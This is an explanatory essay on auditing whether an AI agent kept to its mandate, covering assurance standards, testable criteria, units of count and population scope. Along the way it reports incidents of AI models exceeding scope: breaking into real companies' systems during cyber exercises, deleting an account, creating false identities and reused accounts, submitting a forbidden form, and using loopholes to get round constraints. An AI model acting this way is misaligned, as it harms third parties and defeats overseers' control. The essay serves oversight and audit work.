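# Testing Whether an AI Agent Met Its Mandate: Scope, Population and Exclusions

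## What it means to examine an agent's conduct

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools that change things outside it. It might send emails, place orders, edit files or run commands on other computers. It differs from a chatbot in how little people steer it along the way. According to *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) from the FRC, Britain's audit regulator, an agentic system can pursue a goal across multiple steps without a person instructing each one. Often nobody watches those steps as they happen, so questions about them come up later.

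The organisation that runs an agent sets limits on it through the task, standing instructions, tool permissions and company policies that predate the agent. Together these make up the agent's mandate, which is everything that defines what the agent may, must and must not do in a deployment. To examine the agent's conduct is to take a defined set of its actions over a defined period and test whether it stayed within what the organisation allowed and did what it was told to do. An agent can fail by skipping a required step, even if it respects every prohibition, or by breaking a rule to finish its task. The examiner is the person or body that tests the actions and reports the result. The examined party is the organisation that runs the agent and answers for it.

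Suppose a company's purchasing agent places 48,000 orders between 1 July and 30 September, according to a payment ledger that the agent does not write. Usable records survive for 47,700 of them. The agent's mandate allows approved suppliers only, requires a person's prior approval for any order above 5,000 euros, and forbids splitting orders to stay below that limit. The question is whether the agent kept to those rules over those three months.

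### The assurance engagement

Accountants developed a form for questions like this, the assurance engagement, long before there were AI agents. In an assurance engagement, an examiner uses evidence to reach a conclusion that lets others rely on a statement they cannot check themselves. The audit of a company's accounts is the familiar example. The general international rules for most other subjects are in ISAE 3000, *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). *Structuring Assurance Engagements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), lists five elements of such an engagement: a specific relationship among three parties, a subject matter fit to be examined, criteria to judge it by, enough good evidence, and a written report.

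The three parties are the responsible party, the practitioner and the intended users. In the example, the company is the responsible party because it runs the agent and answers for the orders, and the examiner is the practitioner. The intended users are whoever will rely on the result, perhaps a lender, a regulator or the company's audit committee.

The agent is not a party to the examination. The IAASB has the practitioner request a written statement that the people responsible for the subject have provided all the relevant information they know of. An agent's message that it followed the rules cannot replace that statement, and the examiner has to check the message too. *Attest Engagements*, a US standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires a clearly identified responsible party before the practitioner takes on the work.

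The users matter just as much, because the purpose of an assurance engagement is to raise the confidence of someone other than the responsible party. A review by a company's engineers of their own agent's orders, done for their own information, is therefore not assurance, however good the work is.

In the example, the subject matter is the orders from July to September. The criteria are the mandate rewritten as requirements against which the examiner can test each order. Evidence is whatever bears on whether the orders met those requirements: the agent's own records, the supplier list, the approvals and the payment ledger. The IAASB asks for enough evidence of good enough quality, and requires the practitioner to weigh evidence that contradicts the expected result as well as evidence that supports it. Before accepting the job, the practitioner must also expect to be able to obtain that evidence,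 which may be impossible if the agent keeps the only record of its own actions. The practitioner then states the conclusion in a written report that also identifies the criteria and summarises the work done to reach it.

In an attestation engagement, the company measures its agent's orders against the mandate and presents the result, which the practitioner then tests. In a direct engagement, the practitioner measures the orders against the mandate. The IAASB wrote ISAE 3000 mainly for attestation engagements but allows its use, with adaptations, for direct ones. An examiner who goes through the orders and decides which complied is doing direct work.

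A clean conclusion in an attestation engagement can badly mislead a reader about the agent's conduct. Suppose the company truthfully reports that its agent broke the mandate many times. The practitioner may properly confirm that the report is accurate, and a reader who sees only the clean conclusion could think the agent complied. It helps to check whether the conclusion is about the agent's conduct or the company's report on it.

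The professional practice closest to examining an agent is the compliance audit, which national audit offices carry out on government bodies. Under the *Compliance Audit Standard* (2019) of INTOSAI, the international organisation of those offices, the auditor tells legislatures and other users whether public bodies followed laws, policies and agreed terms. The IDI's *Compliance Audit ISSAI Handbook* (2026), a manual for the same offices, includes activities, operations and financial transactions among the possible subject matter of an audit. An agent examination can use the same structure with little change, with the mandate replacing the laws and the agent's orders replacing the transactions.

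Compliance auditors conclude on whether the subject complied "in all material respects", meaning apart from departures too minor to affect the people relying on the report. According to the Australian standard-setter AUASB, a compliance engagement covers either a specified period or a specified date. For an agent, the period is nearly always what matters, because an agent that obeyed its mandate on 30 September may have ignored it in July.

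Standard-setters have not yet adapted any of this to agents. The March update of the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) contains no AI-specific assurance standard. The closest item is information gathering on other specialised engagements, such as the digital tagging of company reports. The FRC's guidance discusses agents only as tools that auditors use in their own work. In *What boards should demand from AI*, Legara calls ISAE 3000 the natural framework for AI assurance but adds that the AI-specific methods to use within it are still maturing.

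*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) is one attempt at such a method. It adapts the preconditions of ISAE 3000 to claims such as "a person approves every external email". The paper leaves aside materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence, so it does not present its verdicts as assurance opinions. These are large omissions for an examiner facing 48,000 orders, who has to fill them from the general standards.

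Under the IAASB's ISAE 3000, the examiner can be an accountant or another competent practitioner who meets ethical and quality requirements at least as demanding as the accounting profession's. An accountant will probably need help from a specialist who understands agents. The accountant must then assess the specialist's competence and objectivity, and remains fully responsible for the conclusion. RSM's *IAASB issues new amendments on using the work of external experts* reports that revised rules on outside experts apply to assurance engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

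### Reasonable assurance, limited assurance and agreed-upon procedures

Reasonable assurance is the higher of two levels of assurance. The examiner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states directly whether, in the examiner's opinion, the orders complied with the mandate in all material respects.

INTOSAI describes this level of assurance as high but not absolute. The IAASB's reasons are that practitioners test selectively, internal controls have inherent limits, much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive, and gathering and weighing it both require judgement. Selective testing is less of a constraint for an agent's records than for paper invoices, because a program could read all 47,700 surviving order records. The other reasons still apply. A record showing that somebody clicked "approve" is persuasive evidence of approval,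 and reading more records of the same sort does not make it conclusive.

For limited assurance, the examiner does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The examiner may rely on questions to staff and comparisons of totals, and check fewer individual items against outside evidence. The conclusion is worded negatively: based on the work done, nothing has come to the examiner's attention that suggests the orders did not comply. This covers only what the examiner noticed, so its value depends on how thorough the work was. A hurried reader can mistake it for confirmation that the orders complied.

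The IAASB allows limited assurance to range from just above a level that raises users' confidence by a "clearly more than inconsequential" amount to just below reasonable assurance, and says that the level does not ordinarily lend itself to a number. Two limited assurance reports on the same agent could therefore use the same closing sentence after very different amounts of work. This is why a limited assurance report must summarise the procedures and state that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement. Even at the low end of the range, a practitioner who finds reason to suspect a material problem must investigate further until the suspicion is settled or confirmed.

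An agreed-upon procedures engagement gives no assurance. The client and the practitioner agree on a list of checks, the practitioner performs them and reports the factual results, and readers draw their own conclusions. The IAASB's *Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements* (2020) requires findings to be objectively verifiable, meaning that different practitioners running the same checks would get equivalent results. It also warns against phrases such as "we certify" and "we verify", because they suggest an opinion that the practitioner has not formed.

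One of its model reports concerns purchasing. The practitioner obtains a list of 125 contracts, identifies 37 worth more than $25,000, and checks whether at least three pre-qualified contractors bid for each. They did for 36. The remaining contract, worth $65,000, never went to bidding, which management explained as an emergency. The practitioner also compares the contract amounts with the amounts paid and finds differences in 26 of the 37, which management attributes to a rise in sales tax. The practitioner reports these findings without stating whether the emergency was a good excuse or whether purchasing as a whole followed the rules.

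The practitioner draws no conclusion because, as the Australian standard on such engagements from AUASB explains, they have not assessed materiality or the risk of a wrong conclusion when choosing the checks, and so cannot tell whether the evidence would be enough to support one. In the purchasing agent's case, the company might ask the practitioner to check every order above 5,000 euros for an earlier approval. The practitioner could do that flawlessly without examining a single split order, because splitting keeps orders under the limit and the company did not ask for a check for it.

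ICAEW says agreed-upon procedures may give the client what it needs with less effort on both sides, and that seems right for a single factual question about an agent. The IAASB also forbids practitioners to accept a list of checks they know to be inappropriate for the stated purpose. But readers who want to know whether the agent kept to its mandate have to draw their own conclusion from the findings.

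### Evaluations, controls tests and certificates

Other kinds of work on AI are also called audits or assurance, and readers can easily mistake their reports for findings about an agent's conduct.

An evaluation tests an agent before deployment, on tasks that the testers chose. The results are evidence about what the agent tends to do under those conditions, and they may not hold under others. Zhao describes a benchmark for a related problem, flagging agent configurations that grant more privilege than a task needs, with 1,187 configurations from six sources. One set of rules scores 0.654 overall on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that both misses and false alarms lower. The same rules score between 0.411 and 0.961 on the individual sources. The benchmark measures a detector rather than an agent's behaviour, but in both cases a pooled score does not predict the result in a new setting. An evaluation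 also does not show what the agent did once it had real suppliers and real money.

A controls test checks whether the organisation's safeguards are well designed and whether they work, for instance whether the approval step holds an order until a person approves it. The PCAOB lists systems and processes, such as internal control, separately from behaviour, such as compliance with laws. CPA Australia's *Non-financial information assurance* sets out separate Australian standards for the two, ASAE 3150 for controls and ASAE 3100 for compliance. They are easy to confuse because examiners of conduct look at controls too. For reasonable assurance, the IAASB requires the examiner to understand the relevant controls and, if relying on them, to test how well they work.

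A control can work correctly while the agent still breaches its mandate, so a controls test does not establish whether the actions that passed through the safeguards, or went round them, complied. An approval step that triggers above 5,000 euros may work on every order that reaches it, but a single purchase split into two orders of 3,000 euros will never reach it. Settings alone are even weaker evidence. In a case constructed by Zhao, an agent's configuration includes an approval step for emails, but it cannot show whether a person approved the emails the agent sent in March, because it does not record emails. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes a similar gap in software that blocks forbidden actions as they happen, which does not typically let anyone verify compliance afterwards from the records.

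Certification of a management system is even further removed from individual actions. An auditor checks whether an organisation's AI governance, including its policies, roles and risk reviews, conforms to a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. Legara distinguishes this from an audit of whether a specific model is performing within approved parameters, though both are called AI audits. A certificate does not show whether a particular agent kept to its mandate in a particular action. The company could hold one from July to September while its purchasing agent bought from unapproved suppliers throughout.

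## Turning the mandate into requirements that can be tested

A company writes its agent's mandate to get work done, often in several places, such as a task in a prompt, a spending limit in a purchasing policy, and a list of tools in a configuration file. Before testing any order, the examiner has to turn these pieces into criteria precise enough to compare with a record of what the agent did.

### Suitable criteria

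The IAASB allows a practitioner to accept an assurance engagement only if the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. An agent's raw instructions can lack any of these qualities.

Relevant criteria produce information that helps the report's users make decisions. The purchasing agent's prompt may tell it to write order notes in a friendly tone, but a lender has no use for a finding about tone. Complete criteria include everything that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions. A set that left out the ban on splitting orders would be incomplete.

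Criteria are reliable if different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results with them in similar circumstances. "Use good judgement on urgent purchases" fails this test, and the IAASB says that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. Neutral criteria are free from bias. Bias is a risk with agents because the examined party wrote the mandate and may already know where the agent went wrong. A company that has found forty late approvals might suggest that approval within a week of the order was always acceptable. The users must also be able to understand the criteria, so a permissions file written in code needs a plain-language translation.

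Criteria set by law, or by recognised expert bodies through a transparent process, are normally presumed suitable. This presumption does not cover a mandate that one company wrote for one agent, so the examiner has to assess whether the mandate is suitable. For criteria designed for a single engagement, the IAASB considers it desirable that the users or the client acknowledge that the criteria suit the users' purposes. The users also need access to the criteria. A company that keeps its prompts confidential can make the criteria available only to the intended users, but the report must then alert readers to this restriction.

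Sometimes only part of a mandate is testable. The examiner can then examine that part on its own, and may need to explain in the report that the examination does not cover the rest. It is better to find this out before accepting the work, because an examiner who discovers unsuitable criteria later must consider withdrawing, and cannot give a clean conclusion if they continue.

### Auditable claims and their verdicts

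Zhao offers a more mechanical test. A claim about an agent is auditable when someone has specified the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The examiner must also be able to obtain those records. "Our agent is safe" fails the test because it specifies none of these things. All of this must be settled before anyone reads a record, which guards against choosing a wording that the agent happens to pass.

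A claim that every action in scope met a policy can be contradicted, supported or undecidable. It is contradicted when the records establish that at least one authentic action in scope broke the policy. If the breach is an absence, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain the approval must be complete for the relevant period, because otherwise the approval may have been given and its record lost. The claim is supported when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each action met the policy. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

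These verdicts are strict. One non-compliant order among 48,000 contradicts the claim that every order complied, whereas an assurance conclusion "in all material respects" allows trivial departures. The claim is even harder to support, because it needs evidence about every order. If nothing shows what happened in 300 of them, the claim is unsupported even if the other 47,700 complied.

Zhao's worked example starts with a firm's statement that "a person approves every external email". The statement doesn't specify a policy version, period or record. The auditable version is that whenever the agent emailed an attachment to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026, the email complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each such email must fall within a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server. The grant names the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint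 that changes if the file changes. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email, and grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count. The evidence comes from the agent's log, the server's log of grants and the mail gateway's delivery log.

The rewriting makes the claim testable by narrowing it. The new claim excludes emails without attachments, so the test would not cover an agent that pasted a confidential document into the body of a message. It also lets a person approve a batch of documents for one recipient at once, although most readers of the original sentence would probably picture someone looking at each email. Even perfect records would not show what the approver understood. These limits are not flaws in the method, but a company could easily quote the verdict next to its original, broader sentence. An examiner can make that harder by printing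 the narrower claim beside the verdict.

### Structural and semantic rules

P-7 works as a criterion because its terms (recipient, hash, approver and time) correspond to fields in the records. A program can check a structural rule like this one. A semantic rule, such as Zhao's example "discloses no identifying information", depends on what something means, and Zhao says such rules can't be decided from the structure of a record. A program can search messages for names, but a message about "the only heart surgeon on the island" identifies someone without naming them.

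An examiner can replace a semantic rule with a structural one, such as a ban on messages containing national identity numbers. The structural rule is easy to check, but it misses messages that identify someone by description, such as "the heart surgeon". Alternatively, reviewers can read the messages and judge them against written guidance and examples. This keeps more of the original meaning, but the rule will fail the reliability test unless the guidance is clear enough for different reviewers to mostly agree. If neither approach works, the examiner should leave the rule out and say so in the report.

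*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in software that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. The controller can establish that required evidence is present, where it came from and whether an assessment agrees with recorded facts, but not whether the assessment is right, so it sends that question to a reviewer.

Another weakness of structural stand-ins is that an agent may follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Anthropic looked for this in the training of its model Claude Mythos 5. Its classifiers flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of training episodes, depending on the stage, because the model had recognised a constraint and justified bypassing it. In 12.7% of the flagged episodes, the model had found a loophole, for instance by deciding that a shortcut was within the letter of the rules. An examiner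 who tests only for compliance with the letter of the rules would pass some of this conduct.

### The operational envelope

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, put a mandate into formal terms. They designed their "operational envelope" for certifying agents before deployment, but an examiner can apply the same condition to a record of finished work. The envelope has five parts:

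- Π, the actions the agent may perform
- Σ, the domains it may reason about
- Φ, safety properties that must always hold
- Γ, regulatory rules that bound its decisions
- Λ, its autonomy level, from L0 (it only makes suggestions) to L3 (it acts alone within the envelope and reports afterwards)

A trace is the sequence of states and actions in a run, written s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. It complies if and only if the following holds at every step i:

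aᵢ ∈ Π, and domain(sᵢ) ⊆ Σ, and φ(sᵢ) for every φ in Φ, and γ(sᵢ, aᵢ) for every γ in Γ

The example is an agent that works as a compliance analyst at a financial firm. The first term requires each action to be on the permitted list, which includes flagging a transaction, filing certain reports and escalating a case. Approving a loan is not on the list, so it fails this term. The second term requires the matter to lie wholly within the permitted domains, which here are money-laundering rules, customer identity checks and sanctions. The third requires every safety property to be true of the current state. One such property is that the agent never tells a customer about a suspicious activity report on them. The fourth covers the state and the action together, because filing a report may be right in one situation and wrong in another. Failing any term at any step makes the whole trace non-compliant.

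The autonomy level Λ does not appear in the condition. The example agent works at L2, where it must escalate when its confidence falls below a threshold. If it never escalated, it could still satisfy all four terms unless the examiner added escalation as a rule. The notation also does not make a semantic rule easier to check, because somebody still has to decide whether a particular message disclosed the report.

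The condition applies to one step at a time, so testing a rule about a sequence from the current state alone requires the state to include a record of the relevant earlier steps. For one of the example's safety properties, "always verify identity before account access", the state has to record that the verification took place. Testing the ban on splitting orders requires a longer record that includes earlier orders.

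### Three rules for the purchasing agent

Here is one way to write the purchasing agent's mandate as criteria:

| Rule | Requirement | Records needed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved supplier | The supplier was on the version of the list in force when the agent placed the order | Orders; dated supplier lists | Whether the supplier deserved to be on the list |
| Prior approval | For an order above 5,000 euros before tax, a named person approved that supplier and amount before the agent placed it | Orders; approval log | Whether the person read the order |
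| No splitting | If orders to one supplier for the same need within seven days total more than 5,000 euros before tax, a named person approved the total before the agent passed the limit | Orders; purchase requests; approval log | Splits across suppliers or over more than seven days |

The original mandate specifies neither the seven days nor how to treat tax. Such details can change the result, and the examiner has to settle them with the company before looking at the orders.

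Suppose the agent orders office chairs for 3,000 euros on 3 August and more chairs for 3,000 euros on 5 August, from the same approved supplier and for the same new office. Both orders pass the supplier rule and neither needs approval on its own, so a program that checks one order at a time will pass them both. To find the problem, the program has to add each order to the earlier ones for the same supplier and need over the previous seven days. The total is then 6,000 euros, spent without approval. In Tuan and Sanyal's terms, the state would have to include that running total.

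The third rule is also only an approximation. The mandate forbids splitting orders *to stay below the limit*, which depends on the agent's purpose, but the criterion checks only for a pattern. It will flag two routine deliveries of printer paper in a busy week and miss a purchase that the agent spreads over eight days. The company and the examiner could agree to treat every match as an exception, or only as a reason to look closer. I expect the second to be fairer in most companies, but either works if they choose before seeing the matches.

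### When the mandate is silent

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration error. No prompt named the systems in scope or limited where the model could search.

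One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, failed to find the secret on the intended target, then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company. It found a real company with a nearly identical name. The model identified the company as real but treated it as a permitted target because it shared the name and was reachable from the exercise network. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded users' email addresses and deleted a user account.

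Whether this broke the mandate depends on how the examiner treats actions the mandate doesn't mention. If the mandate is a closed list, anything missing from it is forbidden, and the real company was off limits because nobody had listed it. Tuan and Sanyal use a closed list, since any action outside Π fails. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) also uses one, in a proposed standard format for claims about an agent's reliability. The format names both permitted and prohibited classes of action, and a claim fails if the agent's access rights extend beyond the permitted ones. If the mandate is an open list, anything it does not prohibit is allowed, and an examiner working from the prompts alone would find no breach.

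Testers have good reason to apply a requirement that the prompt left out. The mandate includes company policies as well as the prompt, and permission to break into a company's systems has to come from that company. Opus 4.7 could also recognise the problem when somebody pointed it out. Anthropic replayed the incident and asked the model whether it had authorisation, and it said yes in 75% of samples. When then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it did not. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic also found that the phrasing of such questions influences the answers.

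One objection to supplying a missing rule after reading the records is that the examiner is fitting the criteria to the result, and another examiner might supply a different rule. Doing so can also hide the examined party's failure to set a limit, which mattered in the Opus 4.7 incident. In replays from key moments of that incident, the model acted against the real site about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed a long-established business barely changed the rate (67%). A banner on the site stating that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and most of those cases involved reading data rather than changing it. An operator's note prohibiting access cut the rate to zero.

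On balance, an examiner may apply a requirement missing from the prompt if it was in force at the time in another source, such as a law, a contract or a company policy, or if the parties agreed beforehand to treat the mandate as a closed list. Otherwise, the examiner should report the missing requirement as a gap in the mandate, separately from any exceptions. Anthropic made a different kind of judgement when it called the conduct reckless and misaligned, because it was judging how Claude ought to behave whatever its instructions.

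### Conflicting and changing instructions

Instructions can also conflict. Suppose a manager tells the purchasing agent to buy twelve laptops today, but the total is above 5,000 euros and the only person who can approve it is on holiday. The examiner needs to know which instruction ranked higher at the time, preferably from a document that predates the order. If the company cannot show a ranking, the examiner has no reliable criterion for that order and should report the conflict.

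Conflicts between an agent's software permissions and its policy are common and easier to resolve. A purchasing agent's permissions may let it place orders of up to 20,000 euros although the policy requires approval above 5,000. Bhadane and colleagues separate permission to use a tool from authority to make a business commitment. In their example, a junior underwriter has access to the approval function but is not senior enough to approve a property insured for $8.2 million, so the approval is unauthorised even though the software accepts it. By the same reasoning, the purchasing agent still needs approval for orders above 5,000 euros.

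Some tasks cannot be completed within the rules, and the criteria need to cover what the agent should do then. In another of the incidents that Anthropic assessed, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the exercise, but the abort command failed because of a configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, and it broke into a third party's machine. In replays of a different incident, Anthropic told the model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, and every time the model ended the task within four turns of discovering that its target was down. For the purchasing agent, the examiner and the company could agree that stopping and reporting the problem counts as compliance when no approved supplier sells the item.

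If the mandate changes during the period, the examiner has to establish which version applies to each action. Suppose the agent places a 4,000-euro order on 14 August, the company lowers the approval limit to 3,000 euros on 15 August, and the company pays for the order on 16 August. The order needed approval if the rule applies to payment, but not if it applies to placing the order. The controller that Bhadane and colleagues describe selects a policy version only when its date, its transition rule and the cases and actions it covers all fit. When a transition leaves a case under neither version, the controller pauses the action. An examiner reviewing past actions cannot pause them, but can decline to choose a version if the company never specified which one applies.

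An approval can also go out of date. Bhadane and colleagues describe an insurance agent that needs a senior reviewer only for payouts of $5,000 or more. It approves a $4,800 claim itself, but before payment a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it but no longer covers the payment. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, their controller identified 15 approvals that later changes had invalidated. The comparison system was designed to check each approval only once. Because the researchers designed it that way and wrote the cases themselves, the result illustrates the problem without showing how common it is. For the purchasing agent, it is a reason to compare each approval with the supplier and amount in the order as placed, since approval of a 5,800-euro order does not cover one that grew to 7,000 euros.

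The agent may change too. Hsu and colleagues identify a deployment by its model and version, its tools and credentials, its surrounding software, and when that configuration was in force. An examiner can match these dates to the policy versions to see which mandate applied to which version of the agent.

### Signed purchase mandates

Payment companies are working on mandates that software can check from the start. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop it further. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that version 0.2 is still a pre-release. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent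 in Agentic Payments* (2026) describes a related project by the card networks, in which EMVCo is developing a way for participants in a card payment to see what the consumer authorised an agent to do.

AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses "mandate" for something narrower than an agent's whole mandate. A checkout mandate authorises the purchase of particular items, and a payment mandate authorises payment for them. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, which ties them to one transaction. If the user is present, they see the final checkout and approve it. Otherwise, they approve an open mandate in advance, which sets constraints such as a maximum price and names the agent's cryptographic key. When the agent later finds a purchase, it signs a closed mandate for it and presents this with the open one. The merchant checks the purchase against the constraints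 in the open checkout mandate, and the credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, checks the payment against those in the open payment mandate.

This solves several of the examiner's problems, because the constraints exist before the purchase, each mandate identifies the version of its format, and the merchant and the payment processor issue signed receipts. In a dispute, an examiner can recompute the hashes to confirm that the mandates and receipts belong together. The checks must also run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input, rather than in a language model. Anyone who adds a new type of constraint has to define an algorithm for evaluating it. An instruction such as "buy something my mother would like" is harder to express this way than a price ceiling.

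A valid signature does not show that the mandate captured what the user wanted. The shopping agent assembles the mandate's contents after working out the task, and AP2 does not specify how it should do that. The user sees the result on a screen that no language model controls, but may approve it without noticing a missing constraint. The protocol also accepts open mandates signed by agent providers on a trust list, which are less direct evidence of what the user agreed to.

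As with order-splitting, an agent could try to use one open mandate for several purchases, each within the price ceiling. The specification forbids the agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. But that duty falls on the shopping agent, which the specification elsewhere treats as a potential attacker. An examiner would therefore want to collect all the receipts issued under the same open mandate and read them together, but AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep them.

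## Deciding which actions and which period are covered

Once the criteria are written down, the examiner has to decide which actions to judge by them. The population is every action the conclusion covers, including those nobody tests. However careful the testing, the result will not include violations outside the population. Defining the population as "48,000 orders between 1 July and 30 September" assumes that an order is the right thing to count, that one agent placed all the orders, and that the payment ledger lists every one.

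### The unit of count

An examiner can count an agent's work at several levels. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as one search of a supplier's catalogue. Placing an order may take a dozen tool calls. A run is one continuous piece of work and may produce many orders. A task such as fitting out a new office may take several runs.

Suppose the purchasing agent placed its 48,000 orders in 1,200 runs, using 600,000 tool calls. In 24 of those runs, it placed a total of 96 orders with suppliers that were not on the approved list.

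| Unit | Violations | Total | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 96 | 600,000 | 0.016% |
| Order | 96 | 48,000 | 0.2% |
| Run with at least one violation | 24 | 1,200 | 2% |

The highest rate is 125 times the lowest, though both describe the same conduct. The tool-call rate is low because most tool calls, such as catalogue searches, don't buy anything and so could never break the supplier rule. The run rate depends on how the violations are spread across runs. If the 96 orders had come from 96 different runs, the run rate would be 8%, and the other two rates would stay the same.

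The total should also include only actions to which the rule applies. If 1,920 of the orders were above 5,000 euros and 48 of those lacked approval, the agent broke the approval rule in 2.5% of the cases where it could have done so. Dividing by all 48,000 orders gives 0.1%. Violations of the ban on splitting should be counted by purchase, because each one involves several orders. The two chair orders of 3,000 euros together count as one violation.

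A case from July 2026 has the same ambiguity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions beyond the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs, or 8%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%, included such actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one such run in 35, or 3%, and the other five models had none in 44. AISI also warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, since most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. The same results could therefore be accurately reported as 19 violations, 10 runs with violations or a single incident.

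The best unit is usually the one the mandate's duty applies to, which for the supplier rule is the order. If the report also gives the number of affected runs, readers can see whether the violations were scattered or came in bursts. As with the criteria, the examiner should choose the unit before seeing any results.

### Listing the agents

A company that thinks it has one purchasing agent may have many, because the agent may start sub-agents to do part of its work. Each sub-agent may write its own log. If a sub-agent can place orders, those orders belong in the population. The systems that issue credentials and bill for model use are a better source for a list of sub-agents than the agent's own account.

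Product names are not precise enough for the list. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with additional training on respecting boundaries and one without, before choosing the second for release. One of the four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 (a state saved partway through training), which an inventory of released models would have left out.

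Many examinations cover only "production", the systems that serve real users. This is risky for agents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes months of work on containing and monitoring its internal agents, but acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, especially those of outside partners. Those runs counted as tests, but they reached real systems. An examiner can avoid the same gap by asking whether an agent can change anything outside its own environment, whatever the company calls that environment.

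Shared accounts complicate the list further. In the AISI case, one agent created several false identities and left instructions for reusing accounts it had created, which later agents found and used. Accounts and agents therefore might not match one to one. In an ordinary company, the agent is more likely to share a purchasing login with a human buyer. The examiner then needs another way to tell their orders apart, such as a session identifier or a credential that only the agent holds. Orders that nobody can attribute should stay in the population, marked as unattributed. Otherwise the company could remove an awkward order by saying that a person probably placed it.

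### Retries and blocked attempts

Agents repeat actions when something goes wrong. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, told to stop before the final submission of an online form, submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. This counts as one failed task if the unit is the task, or as several forbidden submissions if the unit is the submission. For the purchasing agent, orders can be counted by what the supplier receives. Suppose a supplier's website times out and the agent resends its order. If the supplier receives both, there are two orders. If it receives only one, there is one order and one failed attempt.

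Blocked attempts are harder to classify. Suppose the agent tries to buy from an unapproved supplier and the payment system refuses. No order exists, so a population of orders will omit the attempt, and an agent behind strong safeguards will look obedient even if it tries to break the rules every day. Counting every attempt can overstate the problem, since one run with repeated retries can produce hundreds. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with blocking software switched on, the model often tried a similar action after a block, and the software stopped it again.

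AISI included failed attempts among its 19 actions, and the most serious ones were failures. Including them is useful for studying what an agent is disposed to do, but a lender who wants to know what the company bought needs the completed orders. The examiner can serve both purposes by keeping two populations, one of orders from the ledger and one of refusals from the payment system's log, with repeated refusals of the same purchase in one run grouped together. Combining the two into a single rate would mix completed purchases with refused ones.

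### Drawing the list and setting its ends

An examiner who starts from the agent's log can find orders that broke the rules, but not orders that the agent never logged. The examiner should therefore take a list of actions from a source that the agent does not write, then look for each one in the agent's records. AISI learned of its incident from such a source on 28 July, when security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system.

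The payment ledger is also incomplete, because it omits orders that the company cancelled before payment. The examiner can recover these from suppliers' order confirmations, or can define the population as paid orders and say so in the report. The 300 orders without usable records stay in the population because the agent placed them, even if no one can document how.

An order placed on 28 September may not appear in the ledger until the company pays in October, so the examiner has to read the ledger past the end of the quarter and select orders by the date they were placed. A long run can also continue into the next quarter. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so an agent whose run began on the evening of 30 September could still be placing orders on 2 October. Selecting by the time of each order avoids having to assign the whole run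 to one quarter.

Some rules require evidence from outside the period. Under the seven-day criterion for splitting, an order for 3,000 euros on 28 June and another for the same need on 2 July together exceed the limit on 2 July. The violation falls within the quarter, but the examiner needs the June records to see it. If the two orders are placed on 29 September and 2 October instead, the violation belongs to the next quarter.

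### A date or a period

Buyers of software services will know this distinction from SOC 2, the American accounting profession's report on a service provider's controls over security and related matters. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on the controls as at a single date. A Type 2 report covers a period and includes tests of whether the controls worked during it. The AUASB's Australian standard for controls engagements makes a similar distinction. A conclusion as at a date covers the design of the controls and, if the parties choose, whether the organisation had put them in place. Only a conclusion "throughout the period" also covers whether they operated effectively.

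METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* is a Type 1 report on the platform where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs its tests. The auditor, Insight Assurance, concluded that the controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025 to meet METR's security commitments if they operated effectively on that date. It gave no opinion on whether they did. It signed the report on 16 December, and its opinion does not cover the four and a half months in between.

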